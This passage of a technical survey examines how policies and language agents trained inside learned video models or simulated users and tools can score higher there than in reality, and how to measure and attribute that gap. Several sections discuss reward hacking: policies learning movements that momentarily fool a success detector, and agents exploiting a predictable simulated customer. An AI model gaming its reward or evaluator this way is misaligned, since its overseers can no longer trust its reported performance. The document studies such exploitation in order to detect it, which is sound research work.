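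The conflict with RoboWorld probably comes from differences in the video models and the amount of testing. Jeon and colleagues trained their model specifically for long rollouts and generated more than 500 videos per policy, and their correlation rose with the number of trials. An auditor can't assume that a high correlation for one video model applies to another, even on the same type of robot.

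Jain and colleagues offer an alternative, PolaRiS, that avoids generating contact as video. It reconstructs a real scene from a short scan and simulates object motion with a physics engine. Its correlation with real results averaged 0.9 over six scenes and was at least 0.81 in each. However, they first had to fine-tune every policy on a few hundred simulated demonstrations, because the correlations were otherwise too low for accurate rankings. An auditor who follows this procedure therefore tests an altered copy of the policy.

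### Invented grasps

Contact is difficult for video models partly because of their training data. Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, as Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, so they include few examples of what happens when a gripper misses. Models then typically show the object rising with a gripper that never caught it, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *DreamTrue*.

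Both groups use a similar remedy. They alter recorded movements so that some would probably fail, generate several videos of each altered movement, and train the video model to favour the more plausible ones. They don't need footage of the real outcome, because errors such as a cup rising without being held are visible in the generated video. Li and colleagues trained a network to detect such errors using human labels on about 44,900 videos.

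After this training, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6% on 160 altered movement sequences. The model had followed the commanded movements almost equally well before the training. A video can therefore show the robot's arm in the right place throughout and still show the wrong result for the task.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the better videos gave more accurate policy scores. They used 240 recorded action sequences from four policies on three tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, in the physics simulator RoboTwin 2.0. People judged the generated videos, and the simulator provided the true outcomes. Over the 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, the average error in the success rate was 7.08 points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline.

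The baseline's errors were largest for weak policies. On its fitted line, a policy that never succeeds scores about 9%, and one that succeeds half the time scores about 55%. DreamTrue's line nearly matches the true rates, and its mean bias is +0.42 points. If each of the 24 combinations of policy and task had ten runs, that bias would equal one extra success in 240 runs. The average error of 7.08 points would equal 17 runs, with nine successes too many in some combinations and eight too few in others. The score for a single policy and task can therefore be inaccurate even when the mean bias is near zero.

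This test was also easier than scoring a policy on a robot. The ground truth came from another simulator, and the video model received recorded actions, so a mistake in the video could not affect what the policy did next. Training against visible defects also misses errors that look plausible, such as a video that leaves a cup standing on the table when a real gripper would have caught it.

### Training on imagined success

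A falsely predicted grasp does more damage when the policy learns from it. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the video model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot fails. Reinforcement learning would reward the movements that led to the false success and make them more likely.

WoVR starts with a policy that has learned from demonstrations. In the LIBERO experiments, Jiang and colleagues recorded 1,500 runs of this policy and trained a video model on them. A second, small network estimates from the generated frames whether the task is complete. The policy then makes a group of attempts at the same task inside the video model, and each update favours the attempts that did better than the group's average.

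A policy could exploit this scoring rule, because a rollout counts as a success as soon as the second network's estimate reaches 50%, and the update ignores everything after that point. If the network wrongly passed one frame in 500 and its mistakes were independent, a failed attempt with 100 checks would count as a success about 18% of the time. Mistakes on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the actual share would be lower, but training could still favour movements that briefly raise the estimate to 50% without completing the task.

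Jiang and colleagues try to keep such errors out of training in two ways. First, they start some rollouts from key frames, which are recorded images from just before the original policy tends to fail. A rollout from the beginning of the task has to generate the whole approach before the grasp, and the scene may already be wrong by then. A rollout from a key frame starts at the difficult moment, in a scene that really occurred. MBPO also starts its short rollouts from recorded states, but it picks those states at random.

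They also retrain the video model once, after the first phase of training, on 1,000 runs of the improved policy, whereas Kieto retrained continuously in the ten-hero game. The table shows average success rates. WMPO is an earlier method that trains a policy in a video model without these safeguards.

| Test | Original policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, original policy trained on one demonstration per task | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
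| LIBERO, original policy trained on all demonstrations | 88.1% | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| Real Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Real Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

These improvements are surviving gains, because Jiang and colleagues measured them outside the video model. For LIBERO, the ground truth again comes from a physics simulator. With 90 trials per policy on the real arms, the 29-point gain on the Franka arm has a 95% interval of about ±13 points. The 13-point gain on the Piper arm has an interval of about ±12 points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

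Training in the video model also used the real data efficiently. With the same budget of 2,500 runs, reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO raised a weak original policy's average from 40.5% to only 44.6%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the safeguards on two of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, where the original policy averaged 50.0%:

| Version of WoVR | Average success |
|---|---|
| No retraining, 1,500 runs of the original policy | 75.8% |
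| No retraining, 2,500 runs of the original policy | 77.5% |
| Retraining, but no key frames | 79.7% |
| Retraining and key frames | 82.5% |

Adding data from the improved policy gave 5 points more than adding the same amount from the original policy. Key frames added about 3 points. Both effects are plausible, but the results don't include the variation between training runs, so the smaller one could be due to chance. Most of the improvement occurred without retraining, perhaps partly because the original policy often failed and its recordings gave the video model many examples of failure.

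In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the key-frame idea to longer tasks by starting rollouts at the beginning of each stage, with a separate reward for completing it. On a four-stage phone-packing task, real-world success rose from 30% to 75%. They also found that jerky exploratory movements made the video model's predictions worse, so they smoothed the random variation that the policy uses to try new actions.

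Another group's approach reportedly gives less weight to rewards from hallucinated rollouts. It requires a way to recognise hallucinations, so an invented grasp that looks convincing may keep its full reward. As with MOPO's penalty, the amount of reward removed doesn't measure simulator error.

### Whether correlations survive optimisation

All the correlations reported for video models in these studies come from policies that had never trained to score well in the model that evaluated them. Most had learned by imitating demonstrations. In the Habitat study, the policies had trained in the simulator, and the correlation was 0.18. A video model's correlation might not fall as far, but the Habitat result is a good reason not to apply a figure such as 0.989 to policies trained in the video model.

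The noisy copies of OpenVLA show how the gap can change when a policy moves in unfamiliar ways. If we treat the ordinary policy as the earlier one and the least noisy copy as the later one, the score in the video model rises by about 8 points while success in LIBERO falls by about 57. The surviving gain is therefore about −57 points, and the error-driven gain is about 65. Nobody trained the noisy copy to exploit the model, so these 65 points come from unfamiliar movements alone.

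This makes exploitation harder to find. In the ten-hero game, policies that never trained in the model could serve as controls, but here such policies also receive scores that are far too high. An auditor would have to show that the trained policy is overrated by more than policies that did not train in the model but move just as unusually.

WoVR offers the most direct evidence about training. Jiang and colleagues plotted success during training, both inside the video model and in an evaluation environment, apparently LIBERO. Before they retrained the model, imagined success could keep rising while success in the evaluation environment lagged behind. The gap was smaller after retraining. Gains from model error would produce such a gap, and it appeared even though the method was designed to prevent it.

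The two curves may not be fully comparable, because some imagined rollouts start from key frames while the evaluation presumably starts at the beginning of each task. To compare them, an auditor would need to score the same saved policies from the same starting images in both the video model and the evaluation. The auditor could also score one policy in the video model just before and just after the model is retrained. The policy's real success rate is the same both times, so any difference in the score is a change in the model's error.

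The training scores would also help explain failures, because the final success rate alone doesn't show why a policy failed to improve. On LIBERO's long tasks, a weak original policy had a 13.8% success rate both before and after WMPO training. If imagined success rose during that training, the policy probably learned to use the model's errors. If it stayed flat, the policy learned nothing that the model rewarded.

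A second video model is a weak check if it also learned mainly from successful demonstrations, because it may show the same missed grasp as a success. A stronger test is to run several policies saved during training in both the video model and on the real robot, and see whether the gap between the two success rates grows as training continues. If a model's scores correlate with real results for policies trained elsewhere, they can help decide which of those policies to try on the robot first, but that correlation can't replace paired trials for policies trained inside the model.

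## Language agents trained against simulated users and tools

Language agents, such as customer-service assistants, read messages and call tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. Training them with reinforcement learning takes thousands of practice conversations, and hiring people to play the customer in all of them would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore often have a second language model play the customer, and some have it simulate the tools too.

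*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) calls such a stand-in a text world model. Given the current state and an action, it returns text describing the result, such as a web page, a tool's output or a user's reply. In some systems the language model writes this text itself. In others it writes a program once, and the program produces every result, so the rules stay the same across conversations.

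### Where the simulator enters the reward

Suppose the warehouse trains a help-desk agent to handle refunds, and a language model plays only the customer. The tools can then be ordinary programs, and another program can set the reward by comparing the final database with the correct one. The reward term in the step-by-step identity is then zero. The score still depends on the simulated customer, because the agent can reach the right refund more easily when the customer gives the order number at once than when the customer has to look for it.

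If a language model simulates the tools as well as the customer, its output determines whether a refund goes through, and there may be no database to check at the end. The developer can instead use a language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent succeeded. Errors can then enter through the simulated customer, the simulated tools and the reward.

### Swapping the user in LOGIGEN

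*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the first arrangement. They generated about 20,000 training tasks, each with a database whose built-in rules reject forbidden actions, such as issuing an expensive plane ticket without a manager's approval. The agent earns reward as the database gets closer to the target and is penalized for each rejected action. If four rows are wrong at the start, correcting each one earns a quarter of the total.

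They suspected that agents could learn to exploit the simulated user, so they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate runs, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user at a temperature of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. As in the Doom model, the lower temperature makes the simulator more predictable. They tested both agents at intervals on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user in one series of tests and GPT-4.1 in the other.

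The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward during training, and sooner. Its test scores stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user. With GPT-4.1 as the user, its score on the retail tasks peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less training reward, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

The later decline in scores with GPT-4.1 as the user is better evidence of exploitation than the higher training reward, which may only mean that a predictable customer is easier to serve. Both series of tests used the same tools and scoring programs, so the difference must come from the user. If GPT-4.1 were just a more demanding customer, scores with it would be lower throughout, but they would not start falling while scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 held up. A general breakdown in training would have lowered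 both.

The curves do not show what the agent was doing. It may have learned phrases that drew extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, or become worse at handling any other style of reply. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the evidence appears to rest on one training run per temperature and Zeng and colleagues plot the scores without tabulating them.

Their main result would benefit from the same test. The finished agent completed 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the original model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. Although the training used the safer temperature of 1.0, some of the 38.8-point gain may depend on that one simulated user.

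### What a second simulator can separate

Let A be the score with the simulator used in training, B the score with a different simulator, and R the score with people. Then

A − R = (A − B) + (B − R)

The left side is the return gap. Swapping the simulator measures the first bracket on the right, and only people can supply the second. Suppose the help-desk agent has these success rates:

| | Training simulator (A) | Second simulator (B) | People (R) |
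|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 50% | 48% | 42% |
| Later agent | 85% | 70% | 54% |
| Gain (points) | 35 | 22 | 12 |

Of the 35 points gained in training, 13 appear only with the first simulator, 10 appear with both simulators but not with people, and 12 also appear with people. An auditor who has only the two simulators can remove the first 13 points but may count all of the other 22 as real improvement.

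The two simulators can share errors because language models learn from similar text and developers train most of them to be helpful. If both volunteer the order number in their first message, an agent that never learns to ask for it does well with either.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from people. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play customers in the 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Three separate groups covered every task. GPT-5.2 was the agent for these human customers, and it then handled the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer.

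The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. The second figure is the highest of 31, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates it a little. But the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Success rates were lower with four models that other developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

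The conversations suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human customer typed fragments, got an authentication error and took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and finished in three turns. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, while simulators tended to politely suggest something else.

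A simulated user can resemble a person more closely overall and still produce less accurate success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates at each level. Different groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points on average, while GPT-4o differed from people by about 10 points and GPT-5.1 by about 17. Yet GPT-5.1 scored higher on their overall index of human likeness (73.5 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o). An auditor estimating a return gap should give more weight to success rates than to message style.

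Telling a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

### Ratings from simulated customers

After each conversation, the people filled in a survey about the agent, and the language models rated it too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, or 55% of the range of the three-step scale. It also overstated how willing people would be to use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would start with an inflated score, and the agent could raise it further by learning whatever style the model rates highly.

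The program that scores τ-bench also disagreed with people. It gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as failures or only partial successes. The program may still have been right, because a customer may be happy with a refund that company rules forbid. But how much of the gain survives will depend on whether the developer counts matching databases or satisfied customers. If an agent improves its database score while serving customers badly, it is hacking its reward.

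The study is limited because its participants were acting out assigned problems with no money at stake, and because each task had only three human conversations. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations for quality. In a check against one author's judgement, it wrongly rejected 6 of 40 acceptable ones, so it may have removed some unusual but genuine behaviour.

More importantly for an audit, the study measured the gap for one finished agent, so it doesn't show whether training widened it. LOGIGEN tracked scores during training without human users, and Zhou and colleagues tested with people but didn't train an agent. Measuring the error-driven gain would require testing an early and a later version of the same agent with people. By the calculation for paired trials, a study with as many conversations as this one could measure how much the gap grew to within about 10 points.

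### Simulated tools and the state behind them

A simulated tool has to reply to the agent and track what the call changed. If the help-desk agent issues a refund, the order's status, the customer's balance and the stock count may all need updating. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict such changes, using 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, seven models received the complete stored data and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the data. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

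The table shows how often the predictions matched exactly. GLM-5 is a useful example because it predicted replies better overall than the other models.

| Changes to the stored data | Correct data, all seven models | Correct data, GLM-5 | Correct reply, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 100% | 77% |
| 1 or 2 | 22–50% | 44% | 94% |
| 3 to 6 | 8.5–17.5% | 14% | 81.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 28% | 70% |

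Across all calls that changed something, the models got the data exactly right 10% to 23% of the time. The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from calls that repeat the same simple change many times. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model for this task. It beat all seven models on the overall benchmark but was also almost always wrong when a call made five or more changes.

A wrong state can be hard to notice because the reply can still be correct. In calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave a word-for-word correct reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where their data were wrong. For example, a simulated refund tool could confirm a refund without updating the customer's balance, and neither the agent nor a judge that reads only the conversation would see a problem.

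These figures overstate the harmful errors, because one wrong field makes the whole prediction count as wrong. Some fields, such as a timestamp from the computer's clock, are impossible to predict. Others don't affect whether the agent succeeds, so errors in them add nothing to the return gap. The models also answered without the extended reasoning that some training simulators use, and newer models may do better.

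In other ways the test was easier than simulating a whole conversation. It supplied the correct data before every call, while a simulator used to train an agent has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. These mistakes may matter less in simpler worlds. The survey by Li and colleagues cites models that predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in structured text games. Even at that rate, only about 74% of 30-step rollouts would be free of mistakes if errors are independent.

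### Gains that carried over to real tools

Agents trained with such simulators can still improve in real environments. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the tools and judge whether the agent succeeded, a method they call Simia-RL. The simulator had descriptions of the tools, an example conversation and the history so far, but no working copy of the software. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on office tasks in one application, such as a calendar or a spreadsheet, then tested it in the real software environment on tasks that involved two or three.

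| Version of the agent | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Trained in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Trained in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The last row shows surviving gains of about 7 points on both sets of tasks, more than training in the real environment produced. Li and colleagues suggest the difference arose because the simulator's error messages were more helpful. When an action failed, the real software gave a short, fixed message, while o4-mini explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. If they are right, the agent learned more because the simulator's error messages were unrealistically informative.

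The lead over real training is less certain than the table suggests. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 51 and 55 tasks, so the agent trained in the simulator solved only two or three more tasks in each. These results are good evidence that training in the simulator did no obvious harm, but weak evidence that it works better. The error-driven gain is also unknown, because measuring it requires the agent's scores inside the simulator as well.

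Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised two models' average scores on τ²-Bench by 1.7 and 2.7 points. The tools in that test were real programs, but GPT-4.1 played the customer, so the result doesn't show whether the gains would hold with human customers.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports larger gains with DreamGym, which trains a model to reason step by step about the effects of each action, using a store of real and simulated experience. It also generates new tasks that challenge the current agent. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites, DreamGym beat every alternative by over 30%. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is possible but resource-intensive, agents trained only on DreamGym's simulated experience matched agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

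### Is a consistent simulator enough?

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the real world, as long as its feedback is reasonable and consistent. For example, an agent learning to use a weather service has to request the right city and date and report the answer correctly. It can learn to do this even if the simulated weather doesn't match the real weather.

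The step-by-step identity supports this argument for the weather service. The same behaviour is correct in rain and in sunshine, so the false forecast doesn't change the value of the agent's next state. The argument fails when the false detail determines which action is right. Suppose the simulated refund tool accepts returns after 60 days, but the real company's limit is 30. Even if the simulator does this consistently, the agent can learn to promise refunds that the company will refuse.

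LOGIGEN provides a second objection. The agent's skill failed to carry over when the simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.2, ran at the lower temperature, where it was more predictable. Tang and colleagues mean consistency within a conversation rather than repeated phrasing across conversations, but the result shows that a simulated user can be coherent and still leave an agent unprepared for other users.

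Their own experiments give partial support. They used Qwen3-8B to create tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and judge the results. They trained another copy of the model in this environment, and its score on a multi-turn tool-use test rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. It gained about 2 to 3 points on each of the three parts of τ²-Bench, which is only one to three tasks per part. The first result is more convincing because that test has hundreds of tasks.

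The same comparison included an agent trained with Simia-RL, which did worse than the untrained model on five of six tests. Its score on the multi-turn test fell from 39.9% to 2.0%. Tang and colleagues ran this comparison for a competing method, and some of the loss may come from their setup or from differences in output format. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the gains on office tasks will appear elsewhere.

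Tang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate their simulator, and it gave the simulated users 4.64 out of 5 and the simulated tools 3.77. These ratings are weak evidence of realism, since they came from another language model. The check on the judge, Qwen3-8B, is more informative. The judge agreed with a rule-based scorer on 87% of 410 test cases, but the scorer marked 28% of the judge's approved answers as wrong. The true share of wrong answers is probably lower, because when Tang and colleagues read 20 of the answers that the scorer had marked wrong, half were correct. An agent that trains against the judge may also find errors by the judge that did not appear in these test cases.

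### A gap in four parts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, proposed in June 2026 that researchers divide the gap for language agents in the way that roboticists do. They attribute the gap to four differences:

- Observation: real users make typing errors or write in languages that were rare in training.
- Action: the real system offers many similar tools, while the simulator offers a few distinct ones.
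- Transition: real tools time out or return incomplete results.
- Reward: real use involves costs and delays that the training reward ignores.

Their main example concerns observation and uses figures from an earlier study of tool use in several languages. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. How much this one change in the input contributes to the gap for a real service would depend on how many of its users write in Chinese.

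*AgentRobustBench* (2026) turns the same four categories into tests. It adds distracting tools, temporary failures, noise in user requests and tool descriptions, and misleading information that steers the agent to the wrong tool. These tests can show which disturbances an agent handles badly. But the benchmark's developers choose how severe each disturbance is, so the resulting drops in performance don't show how much each one contributes to the gap between simulation and real use.

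No study described here has measured all four parts for one trained agent. Zhou and colleagues came closest to isolating one source of error, by replacing the simulated user with people and keeping everything else fixed. But the user affects more than one part. Short, unclear messages change what the agent observes, while a customer's decision to give up or volunteer an order number changes what happens next. *EnvSimBench* measures errors in transitions but doesn't convert them into lost reward, and Tang and colleagues' check on their judge covers only part of the reward.

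The parts of the gap may also not sum to the whole. Suppose the help-desk agent completes 80% of tasks in full simulation, 65% with real customers and simulated tools, 60% with simulated customers and real tools, and 50% in real use. Switching to real customers then lowers completion by 15 points if the auditor does it first (from 80 to 65), but by only 10 if the auditor switches to real tools first (from 60 to 50). Averaging over both orders attributes 12.5 points to the customers and 17.5 to the tools, which sum to the 30-point gap.

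Each of the four parts can be real or simulated, which gives 16 combinations. To split a gain caused by simulator error in this way, an auditor would have to run all 16 with both the early and the later agent. Combinations that pair real people with a simulated tool would need volunteers instead of customers, because the tool would confirm refunds that nobody receives.

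## Assigning the gap to individual time steps

Knowing how much of the help-desk agent's gap comes from its customers and how much from its tools shows which component to repair, but not when a conversation went wrong. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap by time step instead. Li, Lee and colleagues start from one recorded run in which a policy earned less in the real environment than in its simulator, then calculate how many of the lost points come from the difference between real and simulated dynamics at each step.

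Li and colleagues' main example is the video game Pong. A trained agent scores the full 21 points in the ordinary game, but only 15 in a version where the screen occasionally goes black. A frame-by-frame comparison would flag every blackout, but they found that only two lowered the agent's score.

### Sharing the lost points between steps

In the help-desk example, averaging over both orders split a 30-point gap into 12.5 and 17.5 points. This averaging is a simple case of the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players join the team one at a time, and each player's share is the average amount they add to the winnings over all possible orders of joining.

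The players are time steps, and a step joins when the model's dynamics replace the real ones at that step. Suppose the warehouse cart earns 6 points less in a real two-step run than in the model. Using the model's dynamics only at step 1 recovers 2 of those points, using them only at step 2 recovers none, and using them at both steps recovers all 6.

| Order of joining | Step 1 adds | Step 2 adds |
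|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (credit) | 4 | 2 |

The credits add up to the 6 lost points, whereas testing each step alone would have accounted for only 2. For a run of T steps, the credit of step t is

φ_t = Σ [ |Z|! · (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] · [ v(Z and t) − v(Z) ]

where the sum covers every set Z of other steps, |Z| is the number of steps in the set, and v(Z) is the number of points recovered by using the model's dynamics at those steps. The step-by-step identity from the first section corresponds to a single order, in which steps join from first to last.

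Testing steps one at a time can also overcount their combined effect. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applied Shapley values to failures of language agents and checked the method on an artificial process that fails only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 0.3. After a failure, redrawing either step alone lowers the chance of failure by 70 percentage points. These two effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 91. The estimated Shapley values were 44 and 45 points, close to the correct 45.5 for each step.

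Li and colleagues define the gap as real minus simulated return, so the fall from 21 to 15 is a gap of −6 for them and +6 here. They also compare one real run with the model's average, so their gap includes any good or bad luck in that run.

### Hybrid rollouts

Li and colleagues find v(Z) with a hybrid rollout that starts from the same state as the recorded run. At the chosen steps, the model supplies the reward and the next state. At the other steps, the rollout copies the recorded run if it is still in the recorded state. If it has moved to a different state, the policy picks a new action and something has to predict the result. The points recovered, v(Z), are the hybrid rollout's return minus the recorded run's return.

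Applying the model's dynamics at every step gives an ordinary simulated rollout, so the credits add up, on average, to the whole difference between the recorded run and the model from that starting state.

Li and colleagues require four properties of any such division:

- A step that does not contribute to the gap gets zero credit.
- A step that does contribute gets some credit.
- If two steps have equal effects, the one whose effect is likelier to come into play gets more.
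- If two steps are equally likely to matter, the one with the larger effect gets more.

Shapley credits provably have all four properties. The proof of the second property also assumes that a step's effects do not cancel. A step that recovers 3 points in one order and loses 3 in the other would get zero credit even though it matters.

The method adapts an earlier one that assigns credit to an agent's actions instead of the dynamics. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) tested the earlier method in a small maze where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Nearly every action earned similar credit when the baseline was a random policy, but the actions after the door earned almost none when the baseline policy could already navigate.

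Credits for dynamics are relative in the same way. If the real cart skids and the model also predicts the skid, that step gets no credit, however many points the agent lost by skidding. The method finds the steps where the model's errors affected the gap, which may not be the steps where the agent performed badly.

### Searching a run by halves

An exact calculation requires the return for every combination of steps, and a run of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ combinations. Li and colleagues avoid most of these combinations by splitting the run into two blocks and treating each block as a single player. They drop any block whose credit per step falls below a threshold, halve the blocks that remain, and repeat until each block is a single step.

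Searching a 100-step run takes seven rounds. If one step is responsible, each round compares two blocks and needs four rollouts, one for each combination. The total is 28 rollouts, the number Li and colleagues report for a Pong run of that length.

Li and colleagues put the computation on the order of 2ᴷ · log T, where K is the number of responsible steps and T is the run's length. It therefore grows only logarithmically with the run's length, but exponentially with the number of responsible steps. Splitting K surviving blocks in half gives up to 2K new ones, so with ten responsible steps a single round could have 20 blocks and about a million combinations. The algorithm would then test a random sample of 100 combinations per round, and the credits would no longer be exact.

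The search mainly assumes that only a few steps cause the gap and that their effects all have the same sign. Suppose one model error makes the cart's real run 5 points worse than the simulation and another makes it 5 points better. If both fall in the same block, replacing the whole block leaves the gap unchanged, so the search drops that block. Li and colleagues also assume that steps within a block don't interact too strongly.

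They argue that effects usually share a sign because systematic model errors tend to hurt a policy trained in the model. But errors can offset each other, as the missing fireballs and unexplained deaths in the Doom model probably did. For such cases, they suggest repeating the search using the absolute change in return. This would not help with the cart, because the algorithm replaces the whole block before taking the absolute value, and by then the two effects have cancelled.

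### Two blackouts in Pong

The Pong run lasted about 1,860 steps. Li and colleagues count 15 blackouts in their main text and ten in an appendix, but in both places they identify the blackouts at steps 536 and 1311 as the two that mattered. The blackout at step 536 led to a lost point, but not until about step 600.

They then ran a repair test on games of five other lengths. For each method, they removed the blackouts it ranked highest, replayed the game, and checked whether the score recovered. They compared the block search with three alternatives: the same credits calculated without blocks; SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain a prediction from its inputs; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the results of altered inputs. The table shows the share of the gap explained. Where at least three of ten attempts succeeded within 5,000 rollouts, the average number of rollouts needed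 is in brackets.

| Steps | Block search | Same credits, no blocks | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% (28) | 100% (750) | 100% (1,020) | 0% |
| 300 | 100% (34) | 100% (4,200) | 20% | 0% |
| 500 | 100% (132) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% (148) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% (156) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The block search's 100% scores mean less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues used its own ranking to decide how many blackouts to remove. They took the shortest list from the top of that ranking that restored the score, so the block search was almost certain to explain the whole gap. They did find that removing only one or two of the 10 or 20 blackouts was enough. The other methods had to restore the score by removing the same number.

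SHAP and LIME were also at a disadvantage because new random draws decided where blackouts occurred in their rollouts, so they could not explain one particular game. The version without blocks is a fairer comparison, and the reduction in rollouts relative to it is large and convincing. However, all ten attempts at each length used the same recorded game, so the table shows that the search is repeatable but not that it works on many different games.

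In the appendix, a step without a blackout also received some credit in games of 500 steps or more. This is harder to explain, because its credit should be zero when the model and the real game behave identically at that step. Removing the step from the game did not improve the score, and it ranked below the responsible blackout. But the search used 132 rollouts at 500 steps, the number it would need if two steps survived (4 in the first round and 16 in each of the next eight), so this step seems to have stayed in the search until the end.

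### Coins, wind and a million steps

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Li and colleagues made two altered versions. In one, the coin looks the same but subtracts 10 points instead of adding 10. In the other, wind pushes the agent one cell to the left on 70% of its jumps.

The block search explained the whole gap in both versions for runs of 100 to 1,000 steps, using 28 to 276 rollouts. Without blocks, the same credits explained none of the gap in the coin version from 500 steps onwards. In the windy version, the share they explained fell from 100% at 100 steps to 20% at 1,000. SHAP did about as well or worse, and LIME never explained more than 30%.

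Li and colleagues write that two of the ten gusts mattered in the longest windy run, but one of their figure captions gives the number as nine. The search used 76 rollouts, which fits two much better than nine.

The longest test used a five-by-five grid world. A hand-written policy circled the goal for a set number of steps before walking to it, and the "real" version subtracted 0.1 points at one, two or five random steps. The block search found every penalty in runs of up to a million steps. Making the run 10,000 times longer increased the number of rollouts less than fivefold. A million-step run needs at most 2,000 rollouts, up to 100 in each of 20 rounds, but each rollout can be up to a million steps long.

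This tests the search well but hardly tests causal attribution. The penalties do not affect where the agent goes, so an auditor could find them in a single pass by subtracting the real reward from the model's at each step. The same is true of the costly coin. Only the blackouts and the wind test whether the method can trace a loss back to an earlier error.

### An unmodified simulator in place of the model

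In all of these experiments, Li and colleagues used the ordinary game in place of a learned world model and the altered game in place of reality. This gave them known errors to look for, but it also made the search easier than it would be with a learned model.

The two games behaved identically except at the planted errors, so most steps had an effect of exactly zero. Li and colleagues could therefore set the threshold for dropping a block at 10⁻¹⁰ points per step. A learned model is usually slightly wrong at every step, so almost every block would exceed that threshold. An auditor would need a higher one and would have to decide how much error to ignore.

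Hybrid rollouts also copy the recorded run only when their state matches it exactly. If a learned model places the cart a millimetre from its recorded position, the copying stops and probably never resumes. The credits then depend almost entirely on the dynamics used off the recorded path.

Li and colleagues leave applying the method to learned models for future work, and caution that such a model may represent states differently from the real environment. They also note that the method needs more computation when many steps are responsible, and that it assumes effects share a sign and no hidden factor influences several steps at once.

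### When a rollout leaves the recorded path

The description of the method contradicts itself about which dynamics apply when the rollout has left the path. The equation for the hybrid rollout and one of the proofs use the model's dynamics, even at steps nobody chose to replace. According to the appendix on the experiments, however, the real environment's dynamics apply there.

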